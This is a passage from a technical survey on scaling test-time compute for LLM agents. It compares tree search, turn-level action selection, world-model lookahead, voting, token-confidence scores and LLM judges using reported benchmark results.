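Where copies are available, choosing among whole attempts is a strong baseline. In the earlier GAIA comparison, choosing among four whole attempts beat both beam search and tree search. *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* also reports these results by difficulty. On the hardest level, choosing at each step solved ten of 26 questions, choosing among whole attempts solved eight, and a single attempt solved seven. The team takes this as evidence that complex tasks benefit from exploring at each step, but a difference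 of two questions is too small to establish that.

The ranking also depended on how the verifier worked. The figures above come from a verifier that was given all the candidates together and picked one. When it scored each candidate separately, whole-attempt selection fell from 63.0% to 59.4%, and tree search fell from 55.8% to 50.9%, which is well below the agent with no search.

Using different models also helped. Four attempts by GPT-4.1 included a correct one for 69.1% of the questions, while one attempt each by GPT-4.1 and three weaker models included a correct one for 74.5%. But every method could branch on GAIA without doing damage, so we can learn little from these results about tasks in which the agent's actions change the world.

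### Returning to earlier states

Tree search lets an agent abandon a bad path halfway and resume from a better point. Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, were the first to show that this helped on realistic web tasks. Their program keeps a list of the pages that the agent has reached. It repeats the following steps:

1. Take the most promising page from the list and return to it.
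2. Ask a model 20 times, from screenshots, whether the task is complete, on track or failing, and average the answers into a score.
3. Have the agent propose up to five next actions, carry out each one, and add the resulting pages to the list.

The search ends when a page scores high enough or the program has examined 20 pages, and the agent then goes to the best page found. To return to an earlier page, the program resets the website and repeats every action that led there, because the browser's back button can lose typed text or the scroll position.

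With GPT-4o as the agent, search raised the success rate from 18.9% to 26.4% on VisualWebArena, a set of 910 tasks on imitation shopping, forum and classified-ad sites. On WebArena, a related benchmark of 812 tasks, the rate rose from 15.0% to 19.2%. Koh and colleagues also compared tree search with choosing among whole attempts on a subset of 200 tasks, using the same scoring model for both. Choosing among whole attempts levelled off at about 30% success with seven attempts, while tree search reached 37%.

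This is the opposite of the GAIA result, but the full tree search used far more computing than seven attempts. A smaller search that used about as much computing as five attempts had a 32% success rate, an advantage of about four tasks. The scoring model mattered more. Replacing it with the benchmark's answer check raised tree search's success rate to 43.5%, and using a weaker model lowered it to 30%.

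Another early method, Language Agent Tree Search (LATS) (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2024), applied Monte Carlo tree search to language agents. This search explores many paths from the states it has reached and uses the results to update its estimates of every state along the way, so it must often revisit promising states. *Lookahead-R* (2026) describes LATS as combining this search with the model's checks of its own work. In *WebOperator*, Dihan, Hashem and colleagues (2025) consider the many trial runs and resets impractical for web tasks.

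Even the simpler search of Koh and colleagues is slow. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024) reports that the search took 12 to 16 minutes per task on VisualWebArena, compared with less than a minute and a half for an agent that acted directly. Gu, Zhang and colleagues, who ran this test, could not run the search on real websites because only the company that runs a site can reset it.

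### Environments that a program cannot save

Restoring a state can be difficult even when the experimenter fully controls the environment. In *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents*, Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues (2025) call an environment non-serializable if a program can't save its state at an arbitrary moment and load it later. Their example is a Docker container, an isolated set of files and running programs in which coding agents often work.

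Copying the files in a container is easy, but an agent may also have started a server, a test run or other background programs. Tools exist for saving running programs, but they do not reliably preserve shared memory or the communication channels between programs. Restored programs may have new ID numbers and lose their links to the programs that started them.

The alternative is to start a fresh container and replay the agent's actions. This repeats every slow compilation and test run. It may also end in a different state, because some results depend on the time, the order in which programs happen to run, or outside systems.

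Zainullina and colleagues therefore used only methods that never return to an earlier point in an attempt. In one, a program sampled four actions at each turn and executed the one that a trained scoring model rated most likely to lead to eventual success. In the other, the same model chose among complete attempts, each run in its own container. They tested both methods on 50 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of real software issues, using an agent based on the open model Qwen2.5-72B.

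| Method | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| Single attempt | 22.8% |
| Choice among four actions at each turn | 32.4% |
| Choice among five attempts | 32.3% |
| Both, with five attempts | 40.0% |
| Both, with ten attempts | 44.1% |

Choosing among actions at each turn and choosing among finished attempts at the end improved results by about the same amount, and combining them kept most of both gains. Choosing at each turn makes every attempt more likely to succeed, so the final choice is made from a better pool. The figures also include a simple form of retry, in which the program started again if a run ended without a submission, for example because the model ran out of room for more text. Retrying alone had raised the single-attempt success rate from 16.2% to 22.8%, and the only check it required was whether the agent had submitted anything.

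### Tree search around an irreversible action

Koh and colleagues recognised that their search was unsafe for actions such as placing an order, and suggested blocking or simulating such actions. Dihan and colleagues built WebOperator, a tree search that can carry out such actions. It distinguishes actions that change only what the browser shows, such as scrolling or opening a menu, from destructive actions that change stored data.

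Before an action, the program treats a click on a button or a press of the Enter key as possibly destructive, unless the label suggests something harmless such as "search" or "back". After the action, it checks what the browser sent to the server. A request that only fetches data counts as safe, while one that submits, changes or deletes data counts as destructive. Only about 37% of the actions flagged in advance turned out to be destructive.

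The later check cannot prevent the action, but it lets the program detect that its map of the site is out of date. The program then discards all earlier states and starts a new tree from the current one. If the flight agent cancels the ticket, the search continues from a state in which the customer has no ticket. WebOperator therefore tries safe actions first and puts off destructive ones.

The program also checks the path back to an earlier page by replaying it in a second browser tab and comparing each page with a stored copy. If anything differs, it abandons the replay and leaves the main tab alone. This protects the agent's place on the site, but both tabs use the same server, so the replay could still repeat a destructive action that the rules missed.

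Tree search helped in this test only with these precautions. On 155 WebArena tasks with GPT-4o, an agent that considered several varied actions at each turn succeeded on 54.8%. Adding plain tree search lowered this to 51.6%. The rule for choosing which action to try next raised it to 58.7%, and checked backtracking raised it to 60.0%. The total gain over the agent without a tree was eight tasks. Before adding any search, the program had already raised the same model's success rate from 47.7% to 53.5% by offering the agent only actions that were possible on the current page and rejecting invalid ones.

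### Choosing among actions at each turn

Turn-level best-of-N needs neither copies nor resets. Bhandari and colleagues test it with two language models, a generator and a selector. At each turn:

1. The generator reads the task and the record so far, and proposes N actions independently.
2. The selector reads the same record and all N proposals, but not the generator's reasoning, and picks the one most likely to make real progress.
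3. The program carries out that action, adds the action and its result to the record, and discards the other proposals.

The attempt ends when the agent submits its work or runs out of time or context, the amount of text the model can take in at once. For the flight agent, the proposals in one turn might be to refuse, cancel the ticket, and look up tomorrow's flights. A good selector would pick the lookup, which leaves the other options open. But if it picks the cancellation, the agent cannot go back and try another proposal.

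The method is a version of one-step policy improvement, an idea from reinforcement learning. A policy $\pi$ is the rule, usually with some randomness, by which an agent picks its actions. Let $Q^\pi(s,a)$ be the chance that the task succeeds if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$ as usual. Let $V^\pi(s)$ be the chance of success from $s$ under $\pi$ alone. The advantage of the action is the difference:

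$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

A standard theorem says that an agent that always takes the action with the highest $Q^\pi$ does at least as well as $\pi$ from every state. A language model that compares a few proposals does not compute $Q^\pi$, and it will sometimes pick a bad one. Bhandari and colleagues therefore prove a result that requires less. If $\pi_N$ is the policy that results from sampling N actions and selecting one, it does at least as well as $\pi$ on average when

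$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi_N},\; a \sim \pi_N}\left[A^\pi(s,a)\right] \ge 0$$

Here $d^{\pi_N}$ describes how often the assisted agent visits each state, with less weight on later turns. The selector can make mistakes in some states as long as its good choices outweigh them. A selector that picks at random has an average advantage of zero, because its choices follow the generator's policy.

If every turn counts equally, the change in the success rate is simply the expected sum of the advantages over all turns:

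$$J(\pi_N) - J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_N}\Big[\sum_t A^\pi(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

Small improvements per turn can add up in long tasks. For example, if the selector's choices raise the chance of success by half a percentage point per turn on average, the gain over 20 turns is ten points. But this doesn't help anyone choose a selector, because the advantages of its choices are unknown in advance, and saying they have a positive sum is the same as saying the success rate is higher.

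The experiments used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 long tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. The generators were Qwen3.6-35B and the larger K2-Horizon-375B, and the selectors were Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, all open models. The agent tried each task four times in each configuration. The success rates below combine both selectors' results, with a range where they differed.

| Generator | Proposals per turn | Attempts that passed | Wrong submissions | Average turns | Output tokens compared with one proposal |
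|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 1 | 47.5% | 44.9% | 65 | 1 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 4 | 52.8% | 38.5% | 40 | 5.2–5.7 times |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 8 | 55.2% | 34.6% | 34 | 8.2–8.7 times |
| K2-Horizon | 1 | 73.3% | 20.2% | 70 | 1 |
| K2-Horizon | 4 | 77.9% | 19.5% | 41 | 3.6–3.9 times |
| K2-Horizon | 8 | 76.7% | 20.9% | 34–37 | 5.6–6.3 times |

If the attempts were independent, the standard error of these gains would be about three points. Qwen's gain of nearly eight points is therefore fairly convincing, while K2-Horizon's smaller gain is less certain.

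The selector seems to have helped the two generators in different ways. Qwen submitted fewer wrong solutions. K2-Horizon, the stronger generator, submitted about as many wrong solutions as before, but fewer of its attempts ran out of context or ended in an error. With four proposals, these failures fell from 6.4% of attempts to 2.1%, which accounts for nearly all of its gain.

The individual choices support this. Compared with a random choice among the same proposals, the selectors more often picked actions that edited a file or ran a test, and less often picked ones that only read a file or had a malformed command. A separate model reviewed attempts on 36 harder tasks and found that the share with loops of repeated failed commands was 14 to 18 percentage points lower with the selectors.

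The attempts took 40 to 50% fewer turns, partly because the selectors tended to choose actions that chained several commands together, but they did not use less compute. The token counts in the table include only what the models wrote, not the growing record that the selector must read at every turn. More attempts also reached the fixed eight-hour limit before finishing.

### When the selector is no stronger than the agent

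The selectors in this experiment were more capable than the agents they assisted. In public evaluations on the same benchmark, Kimi-K3 alone passed about 88% of tasks, and Bhandari and colleagues give DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score as 82% in one place and 90% in another. The best result for an assisted agent was 77.9%. The public evaluations used a different harness (the software that passes a model's actions to the environment and returns the results), but Bhandari and colleagues expect this to make only a modest difference.

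So a user with access to the selector would probably have done better to let it do the whole task. Using it only to choose was not clearly cheaper either. With K2-Horizon, the selector wrote 67,000 to 107,000 tokens per attempt, while K2-Horizon working alone wrote about 72,000. The experiment shows that a strong model can steer a weaker one by choosing among its proposals, but it can't show how much of the benefit comes from choosing and how much from the stronger model's knowledge.

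*Mid-Harness* (Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026), a concurrent study, also had models choose among proposed commands. In some tests, the generator selected its own actions. The main generator was TMAX-9B, a small model trained for terminal work, and the tasks came from TerminalBench-Lite, an easier benchmark related to Terminal-Bench.

| Selector, with eight proposals per turn | Attempts that passed |
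|---|---|
| No selection | 50.0% |
| TMAX-9B, comparing all eight at once | 51.0% |
| TMAX-9B, comparing them in pairs | 54.8% |
| TMAX-9B, in pairs, after training on GPT-5.6 Sol's comparisons | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, comparing all eight at once | 68.0% |

The small model, TMAX-9B, often proposed useful actions but failed to choose them. Success rose by 18 points when GPT-5.6 Sol chose among TMAX-9B's proposals, but when TMAX-9B chose, it rose by one point with the same selection procedure and about five with the best untrained procedure. More proposals did not solve this problem, since doubling them from four to eight raised success by less than two points when TMAX-9B compared them all at once.

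Self-selection still helped somewhat, including with larger models. Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 550 billion parameters, improved from 50.9% to 56.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by comparing its own proposals in pairs. This gain is similar to those Bhandari and colleagues found with stronger selectors, so part of those gains may not require a stronger model. In seven tests with other models, benchmarks or harnesses, self-selection raised scores by between 0 and 5.6 points.

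Comparing proposals in pairs works better but uses far more output tokens. Eight proposals form 28 pairs, and the comparisons for one attempt took about 126,000 output tokens, compared with 600 when the model saw all the proposals at once. TMAX-9B did slightly better when it named the better action without writing out any reasoning, which also reduced the estimated cost by about a fifth, but the smaller and larger versions did worse without written reasoning.

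Choosing at each turn also combined well with choosing among whole attempts, as it had for Zainullina and colleagues. With TMAX-9B judging three complete attempts, best-of-three reached 55.1% success, and 66.3% when the trained selector had also guided each attempt. The judge recovered about a quarter of the headroom without the selector and half with it. For the 4-billion-parameter version of the model, best-of-three without the selector lowered success from 38.8% to 34.7%, because the model judged its own finished attempts too poorly.

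Kang and colleagues had another model review cases in which the trained selector disagreed with GPT-5.6 Sol. About two thirds of the cases the reviewer classified as clear mistakes concerned what a command would do, or whether it would work in the current state of the system. A turn-level selector has to predict this before any result is available.

### Predicting the result before acting

A world model predicts how an environment will respond to an action. WebDreamer, a web agent built by Gu and colleagues, uses one to compare actions before choosing. The agent proposes several actions and drops those that seem irrelevant. For each remaining action, a language model briefly describes how the page would change. Given another prompt, a language model rates the imagined result several times as complete, on track or incorrect, and the program averages the ratings. The agent then takes the action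 with the best average and repeats the process from the page that actually appears.

WebDreamer needs no resets, so it also works on live websites. With GPT-4o in every role, it raised success from 26% to 37% on 100 tasks from Online-Mind2Web, which uses real sites. On Mind2Web-Live, which also uses real sites, success rose from 20.2% to 25.0%. On VisualWebArena, where tree search was possible, WebDreamer succeeded on 23.6% of tasks, compared with 17.6% for the agent acting directly and 26.2% for tree search. It took about three or four minutes per task, roughly a quarter of the time tree search took.

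To test whether comparing several actions could explain the gain without the predictions, Gu and colleagues removed the simulation and had the same model score the proposed actions directly. On the shopping tasks, this improved only slightly on the basic agent and fell well short of the full method. The quality of the predictions also mattered. Using an untrained 7-billion-parameter model as the world model gave no improvement on VisualWebArena. Training that model on 3.1 million examples of web pages before and after an action raised success to 21.9%.

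A world model can learn what usually happens, but it can't supply facts found only in the environment. It may correctly predict that cancelling a ticket leads to a confirmation page and then a search for new flights, but it can't determine whether tomorrow's flight still has a seat. The flight agent can find that out with a search that changes nothing, and should do so before it cancels. Simulation is more useful when no such harmless check is available, such as before clicking an unfamiliar button that may submit a form.

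### How errors accumulate over several steps

WebDreamer can also simulate several actions in a row, basing each prediction on the previous one. On Online-Mind2Web, looking one step ahead worked best, while looking two or three steps ahead still beat the basic agent, but by less. Gu and colleagues found that the simulation tended to invent convenient next actions, such as clicking a button that the predicted page did not contain. After a few steps, most options seemed to lead to success, so the scores no longer distinguished between them.

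Small errors add up even without such inventions. If each predicted step is right 90% of the time and an error spoils everything after it, a five-step prediction is right only 59% of the time. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) gives a more general limit for world models that represent a state as a list of numbers. If each one-step prediction is off by at most $\epsilon$, and the model multiplies an existing error by at most $L$ at each step, then the error after $K$ steps is at most

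$$\epsilon\left(1 + L + L^2 + \cdots + L^{K-1}\right)$$

With $L = 1$, the error after five steps is at most five times the one-step error. With $L = 1.5$, it can reach about 13 times the one-step error. These are upper limits, so a particular model's error may be smaller. A written description of a web page has no such simple measure of error.

Search can make a world model's errors more harmful because it selects the predicted future with the highest score. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) explains that a planner may find paths that succeed only because of mistakes in the model. This is the winner's curse again, now caused by errors in the world model as well as in the verifier.

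For the same reason, single-step accuracy is a poor guide for choosing a world model. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a world model on a simple navigation task without a language model. For nearby goals, success rose from 78% to 84% to 94% as the one-step error fell. For more distant goals, the least accurate version succeeded 54% of the time, while the two more accurate ones succeeded 12% and 20% of the time, both below the rate for an agent that moved at random.

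WebDreamer limits the effect of wrong predictions by executing only one action before it predicts again, so each round of predictions starts from a real page. Later systems apply the same basic procedure in other settings. *Computer-Using World Model* (2026) predicts the next screen of a desktop program for each proposed action. *Seer* (2026) helps small research agents compare possible tool calls before making one, and Lookahead-R predicts whether a tool call will succeed, how long it will take and how useful it will be. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes the choice of depth as a trade-off, since looking only a step or two ahead takes little compute but misses later consequences, while the number of possible futures grows exponentially with depth.

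Other recent work is less encouraging. WebDreamer's program automatically simulates every candidate action. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) instead let the agent decide at each turn whether to simulate an action or carry it out, and found that agents made poor use of the option. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) studied lookahead over several candidate actions, as in WebDreamer, but with agents that had a tutorial for the task. A good tutorial already describes the results of the right actions, which may leave a world model little to add.

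## Choosing by agreement or confidence, without a verifier

A selector that compares proposed actions needs a capable model to judge them. Two other methods take less compute and use only what the agent has already produced. Voting picks the result that the most attempts reached, and confidence-based selection picks the attempt whose text the model generated with the highest confidence. Voting works in mathematics because answers are short and wrong attempts tend to reach different answers, but in agent work, results may be long and many attempts may make the same mistake.

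### When agreement is evidence

Suppose an airline manager asks an agent how many passengers the airline rebooked last quarter. She means the financial quarter, which doesn't match the calendar quarter. Two of five attempts use the right dates and report 3,870. The other three use the calendar quarter but do everything else correctly, so they all report 4,120, which wins the vote. If the three had made unrelated mistakes, such as skipping a page of records or counting cancellations, they would have reported three different numbers, and 3,870 would have won with two votes.

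In both cases 40% of the attempts are right. The difference is how often the wrong ones coincide. Let an attempt be right with probability $p$ and give wrong answer $j$ with probability $q_j$. A second attempt matches a right one with probability $p$, and it matches a wrong one with average probability $\sum_j q_j^2/(1-p)$. Agreement between two attempts therefore makes their answer more credible only if

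$$p > \frac{\sum_j q_j^2}{1-p}$$

In other words, a correct attempt must be more likely than a wrong one to match another attempt. If every wrong attempt shares the calendar misreading, the right-hand side is 0.6, and two matching answers are correct 31% of the time, less often than a single answer is. If the wrong answers are spread evenly over six numbers, the right-hand side is 0.1, and two matching answers are correct 73% of the time.

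A vote over many attempts works only if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. *Certified Self-Consistency* describes the majority vote as an estimate of the model's most probable answer, and that answer may be wrong. More attempts only make the estimate more precise. With the shared misreading, the vote is right 32% of the time over five attempts and 15% over 25. With the scattered mistakes, it is right 60% of the time over five attempts and more than 90% over 25.

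Adding a second model helps if it makes different mistakes. Suppose it is also right 40% of the time, but its typical error is to count bookings instead of passengers. In an even mix of the two models, 40% of answers are right and each wrong number gets 30%, so the correct answer now tends to win a large vote. If the second model also uses the calendar quarter, that wrong number still gets 60% and tends to win.

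Real models share many errors. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, pooled 125 answers per question from five open models on four sets of yes-or-no questions. No voting rule consistently beat a single answer. They call this the most favourable setting for voting, but it is also a harsh one, because with only two possible answers, all wrong answers coincide. Their results on open-ended mathematics are more informative, and there the models gave the same wrong answer on 53% of the problems where several of them erred. The models even tended to agree when asked to pick a letter after a string of random characters, a task with no correct answer.

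### Search agents

Voting is easiest with search agents because they usually finish with a short answer. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) ran four models ten times each on 200 questions that require combining facts from several documents. The agents could search for a document, read it and submit an answer.

| Model | Single attempt | Majority of three | Accuracy when all three agree | Questions on which all three agree |
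|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Voting added at most two points. Mehta attributes this to systematic errors by the agents. On 5.5 to 10% of questions, depending on the model, an agent took nearly the same path every time and its majority answer was wrong. *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* reports a similarly small gain on GAIA. Voting over four attempts solved 56.8% of the questions, one point more than a single attempt but about six points less than having a model compare the four results.

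Agreement was more useful for deciding whether to answer. For three of the four models, answering only when three attempts agreed raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points but left roughly two questions in five unanswered. Some of this gain reflects difficulty, since an agent's attempts agree more often on easy questions. When Mehta controlled for difficulty, the link between consistent behaviour and correctness weakened for the other models and vanished for Claude. An airline could still send cases to a person when the attempts disagree, without knowing why they disagree.

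### Results that never match exactly

Voting on edited files, bookings or reports requires a rule for which results count as the same. One option is to compare the final states of the environment, but good results may differ in detail while refusals match exactly, as with the four flight attempts. A program that compares only flights and dates can count votes, but it will miss an attempt that charged the wrong card. Choosing the right fields requires knowing which details matter for the task, and that is much of what someone would need to know to write a verifier.

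Consistency across runs can even be a bad sign. In an expense task from *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of work in business software, the model Doubao scored 0.10 in all three runs, while Qwen scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another.

Another option is to group attempts by meaning. Universal self-consistency does this by showing a model all the responses and asking which one is most consistent with the rest. *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (Kang, Zhao and Song, 2025) found that this method scaled poorly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On grade-school mathematics, accuracy fell from 87.3% with eight responses to 85.7% with 64. On programming problems, the method did worse than taking the model's most likely output, although it helped a larger Qwen model. Agent records are much longer than these responses, so fewer fit in one prompt.

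### Voting on the next action

Single actions are easier to match than whole attempts. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-120B propose several actions on each web page. A small prompted model merged proposals that meant the same thing, such as answering "N/A" and answering "Not found", and the agent then took the most common action.

| Proposals per step | WebArena-Lite, 165 tasks | Online-Mind2Web, 300 tasks |
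|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.8% | 22.6% |
| 5 | 42.4% | 20.2% |
| 10 | 43.2% | 17.9% |
| 20 | 43.0% | 15.1% |

Voting helped modestly on the first benchmark but hurt performance on the second, where tasks take more steps. Lee, Erdogan and colleagues suspect that votes were split among actions that differed only in wording, which would mean the merging step missed many of these duplicates. Voting itself may also be a cause, because as the number of proposals grows, the agent almost always takes its most likely action. This prevents occasional mistakes, but when the most likely action is wrong, it also keeps the agent from sometimes choosing the right one. If the agent proposes the right action 30% of the time and one particular wrong action 50% of the time, a vote over 20 proposals lowers the chance of picking the right action from 30% to about 16%.

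Letting the same model choose from the merged list, with the vote counts in view, worked better on Online-Mind2Web. With five proposals it raised success from 20.2% to 27.4%. But this arbiter sometimes overruled a correct action that nearly all proposals had agreed on. Lee, Erdogan and colleagues therefore measure disagreement at each step by the entropy of the votes,

$$H_t = -\sum_a p_t(a)\log p_t(a)$$

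where $p_t(a)$ is the share of proposals for action $a$. Entropy is zero when all proposals agree and rises as they spread out. Failed attempts had higher entropy on average. Their final method calls the arbiter only when disagreement is high, and it beat plain voting on three web benchmarks with fewer tokens than sampling heavily at every step.

### Merging answers from different agents

Voting discards everything in an attempt except its result, while merging lets a model use the losing attempts too. In *TUMIX* (2025), by Chen, Chen and colleagues, one model runs as 15 agents with different instructions and tools. Some agents only reason in text, while others can run code, search the web or do both. In each round, every agent reads the question and all the reasoning and answers from the previous round, then writes a new answer. After at least two rounds, a prompted model decides whether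 to stop. Once it does, the agents vote.

| Method, with Gemini-2.5-Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer without tools | 21.6% | 84.6% | 87.3% |
| Majority vote, one type of agent with tools | 28.4% | 84.9% | 94.3% |
| TUMIX | 32.3% | 87.9% | 96.7% |

The vote and TUMIX used about the same number of model calls, so TUMIX's gain of two to four points comes from the variety of agents and the sharing. In a separate test with a fixed number of calls, 15 different agents did better than three agents sampled five times each, which did better than one strong agent sampled 15 times. Adding more types of agent beyond about 12 had negligible benefit.

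When agents shared their answers, coverage fell with every round because they abandoned correct answers that few others supported. On Humanity's Last Exam, coverage reached 65% or more, but even a larger version of the system had a final accuracy of only 34.1%. The agents converged until nearly all were right or nearly all were wrong. Their final agreement is therefore weaker evidence of correctness than agreement in the first round, when they had not yet seen one another's answers.

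These questions all have short answers, and the agents' tools only look things up or calculate. Merging could also suit reports, since a model can add a fact from one draft to another that lacks it, but it doesn't suit bookings that the agents have already made. Merged code is a new program that none of the agents has run.

### From token probabilities to a score

A confidence score needs no matching results, so it can rank code or reports. At every position in its output, a language model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The simplest score averages the logarithms of the probabilities of the tokens that the model actually wrote. Kang, Zhao and Song found that this tends to reward long or repetitive text, including responses that never reach an answer. Their alternative, self-certainty, measures how far the whole distribution is from uniform. For $n$ output tokens and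 a vocabulary of size $V$, it is

$$-\frac{1}{nV}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\log\big(V\,p_i(j)\big)$$

With a vocabulary of four tokens, a position where each token has probability 0.25 scores 0. If one token has probability 0.7 and the others have 0.1 each, the position scores 0.43. If one has 0.97 and the others have 0.01 each, it scores 2.08. The program averages the scores over all positions in each response and keeps the response with the highest average.

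On standard competition mathematics problems, choosing the most self-certain of 64 responses gave 56.7% accuracy, compared with 49.1% for the first response and 63.4% for a plain majority vote. The two signals can be combined by giving the response ranked $r$ out of $N$ by confidence $(N-r+1)^p$ votes, where $p$ here controls how much the ranking counts. With $p = 1.2$, accuracy reached 64.1%, so confidence added little where voting was possible. Voting wasn't possible on programming problems, but choosing the most self-certain response beat using the model's most likely output for both models tested.

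*Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* (Kong, Hui and colleagues, 2026) later found that a similar score, based on the five most probable tokens at each position, can favor wrong solutions on hard problems. Across a set of programming problems, GPT-OSS-120B's correct solutions had higher average confidence than its wrong ones. But on problems it solved less than 20% of the time, wrong solutions averaged 9.03 and correct ones 8.79. The overall pattern probably comes largely from easy problems, on which the model is both confident and correct. Differences in confidence between easy and hard problems don't help a selector, which only compares attempts at the same problem.

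Kong and colleagues argue that on a hard problem, high confidence near the start often means that the model has settled on an approach too soon. In one of their examples, the confident solution immediately adopted a rule for when to stop searching a tree, and the rule was wrong. The less confident one spent thousands of tokens questioning the same rule and found the mistake. Their consilience score therefore rewards confidence at the end and penalises it at the beginning:

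$$S = C_{\text{final}} - \alpha\, C_{\text{initial}}$$

The two terms are the average confidence in the last and first fifths of the reasoning, after skipping the first 5%, and $\alpha$ is 3. The score leaves out the final answer because the model is usually confident when it restates a conclusion.

With 64 samples, this raised GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on the programming problems from 65.7% to 69.7%, while self-certainty lowered it to 64.5%. But accuracy fell to 62.2% when the score included the final answer. Voting was still far more accurate where answers could be compared. On a set of contest mathematics problems, GPT-OSS-20B solved about 77% with one response, 81% with the best consilience variant and 93% with a plain vote.

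### Confidence in an agent's record

Scoring a whole agent attempt by the model's confidence is harder. Much of the record consists of tool outputs that the agent didn't write. If the score includes them, it partly measures how predictable a web page or file was. Even if the score leaves them out, the agent copies names, file paths and booking numbers from them, and a model is nearly certain of each token when it copies. An attempt that copies a lot can therefore get a high confidence score even when the agent is doing the wrong thing. Different attempts also see different outputs, so their scores aren't directly comparable. A model that has read a misleading page may be very confident in the conclusions it draws from that page.

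Average confidence also becomes less sensitive to any single token as the output gets longer. If an agent writes 10,000 tokens and its confidence in the one that sets the travel date drops from 12 to 2, the average falls by only 0.001. Ordinary differences in phrasing can easily change the average by more than that.

Kong and colleagues avoid most of these problems by scoring only the reasoning before one action. Their coding agent works normally until it proposes a large file edit. The program then samples 32 versions of that step, keeps those that use the same editing command, and carries out the one with the highest consilience score. On SWE-bench Verified, this raised the share of issues resolved from 23.0% to 26.9% with GPT-OSS-120B and from 65.3% to 67.3% with Qwen3-Coder-Next. The gain with Qwen is only about twice the run-to-run variation of about one point, and the runs took 18 hours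 instead of eight. The test didn't compare the method with plain confidence or another selector, so we can't tell how much the penalty on early confidence contributed.

Lee, Erdogan and colleagues gained less from using token confidence in their web agents. They tried several versions of DeepConf, an earlier method that uses token confidence to filter or weight votes. The best version scored 43.8% on WebArena-Lite, compared with 43.2% for plain voting. On Online-Mind2Web, the versions scored between 18.3% and 24.7%, compared with 22.6% for a single proposal.

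Asking an agent how confident it is does little to identify correct answers. Mehta had three models rate their confidence in their own answers from 0 to 100 after each run. These ratings separated right answers from wrong ones with scores of 0.48 to 0.55, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement across runs scored 0.65 to 0.74.

### Adding an imperfect verifier to the vote

A verifier too weak to pick the right answer on its own can still change the result of a vote. If each attempt's vote is weighted by its verifier score, the right answer wins when its share of attempts times its average score is higher than the same product for every wrong answer. In the airline example, where 40% of attempts are right and 60% are wrong, right attempts would need an average score more than 1.5 times that of wrong ones.

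Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency, a method from Fadeeva and colleagues, changes which answers are common before the vote. It accepts or rejects each reasoning step at random, with probabilities that depend on verifier scores. With a 1.5-billion-parameter generator and verifiers based on a 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on five sets of reasoning questions was as follows.

| Method | Average accuracy | Estimated computing, relative to a plain vote |
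|---|---|---|
| Single sample | 47.9% | 0.05 |
| Plain vote over 25 | 56.2% | 1 |
| Vote over 25 weighted by verifier scores | 59.4% | 5.7 |
| Beam search with the step verifier | 46.0% | 7.6 |
| Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency | 63.1% | 6.5 |

Beam search used the same step verifier as Fadeeva and colleagues' method but did worse than a single sample, so the way a program uses an imperfect verifier can matter as much as the verifier itself. Their method also held up better than beam search when they added random noise to the scores, most clearly on science questions.

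None of these tests involved agents. An agent's program could reject proposed actions in the same way, since a proposal is only text until the program carries it out. But the method also relies on a predictor of eventual success, which was trained on ten continuations of each partial solution. Collecting those continuations for an agent requires resetting the environment to an earlier state.

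## Judging a finished attempt from its record

Voting and confidence scores use little of what an agent did, whereas a language model that reads the whole trajectory can use all of it. In the flight example, the agent that booked the wrong date told the customer that everything was in order, but its trajectory also contains the booking command with the wrong date. A careful reader could catch the mistake without touching the airline's system, so this kind of verifier is safe to use after any attempt, though it can only judge what the record contains.

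### The plain judge prompt

The simplest verifier of this kind is a prompted model, usually called a judge. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) uses two typical prompts. With the first, the judge receives the task, the available tools and a trajectory, and decides whether the final answer is correct. With the second, it receives two trajectories and picks the one that produced the better answer. The second prompt instructs the judge to compare the final answers or states first, then check the steps for faulty logic, invented facts and misused tools.

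These prompts need no training data and work for any task that leaves a written record. However, a judge that grades on a short scale often gives two attempts the same grade, so the selector has to guess between them. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports such ties in 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench, the set of command-line tasks.

The order in which the judge sees the attempts can also affect its verdict. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) used a judge to compare pairs of attempts while training an agent. In one training run, the judge picked the attempt shown first about 60% of the time. Randomising the order keeps this bias from favouring any particular attempt, but adds noise to the verdicts.

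Long records are harder to judge. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) found that judges were fairly stable on trajectories of under 4,000 tokens, but their accuracy dropped sharply above 32,000, where several did worse than chance. Accuracy fell most for judges that compared two trajectories in one prompt, probably because they had twice as much to read. Some judges also favoured attempts with more tool calls, even when the calls were irrelevant.

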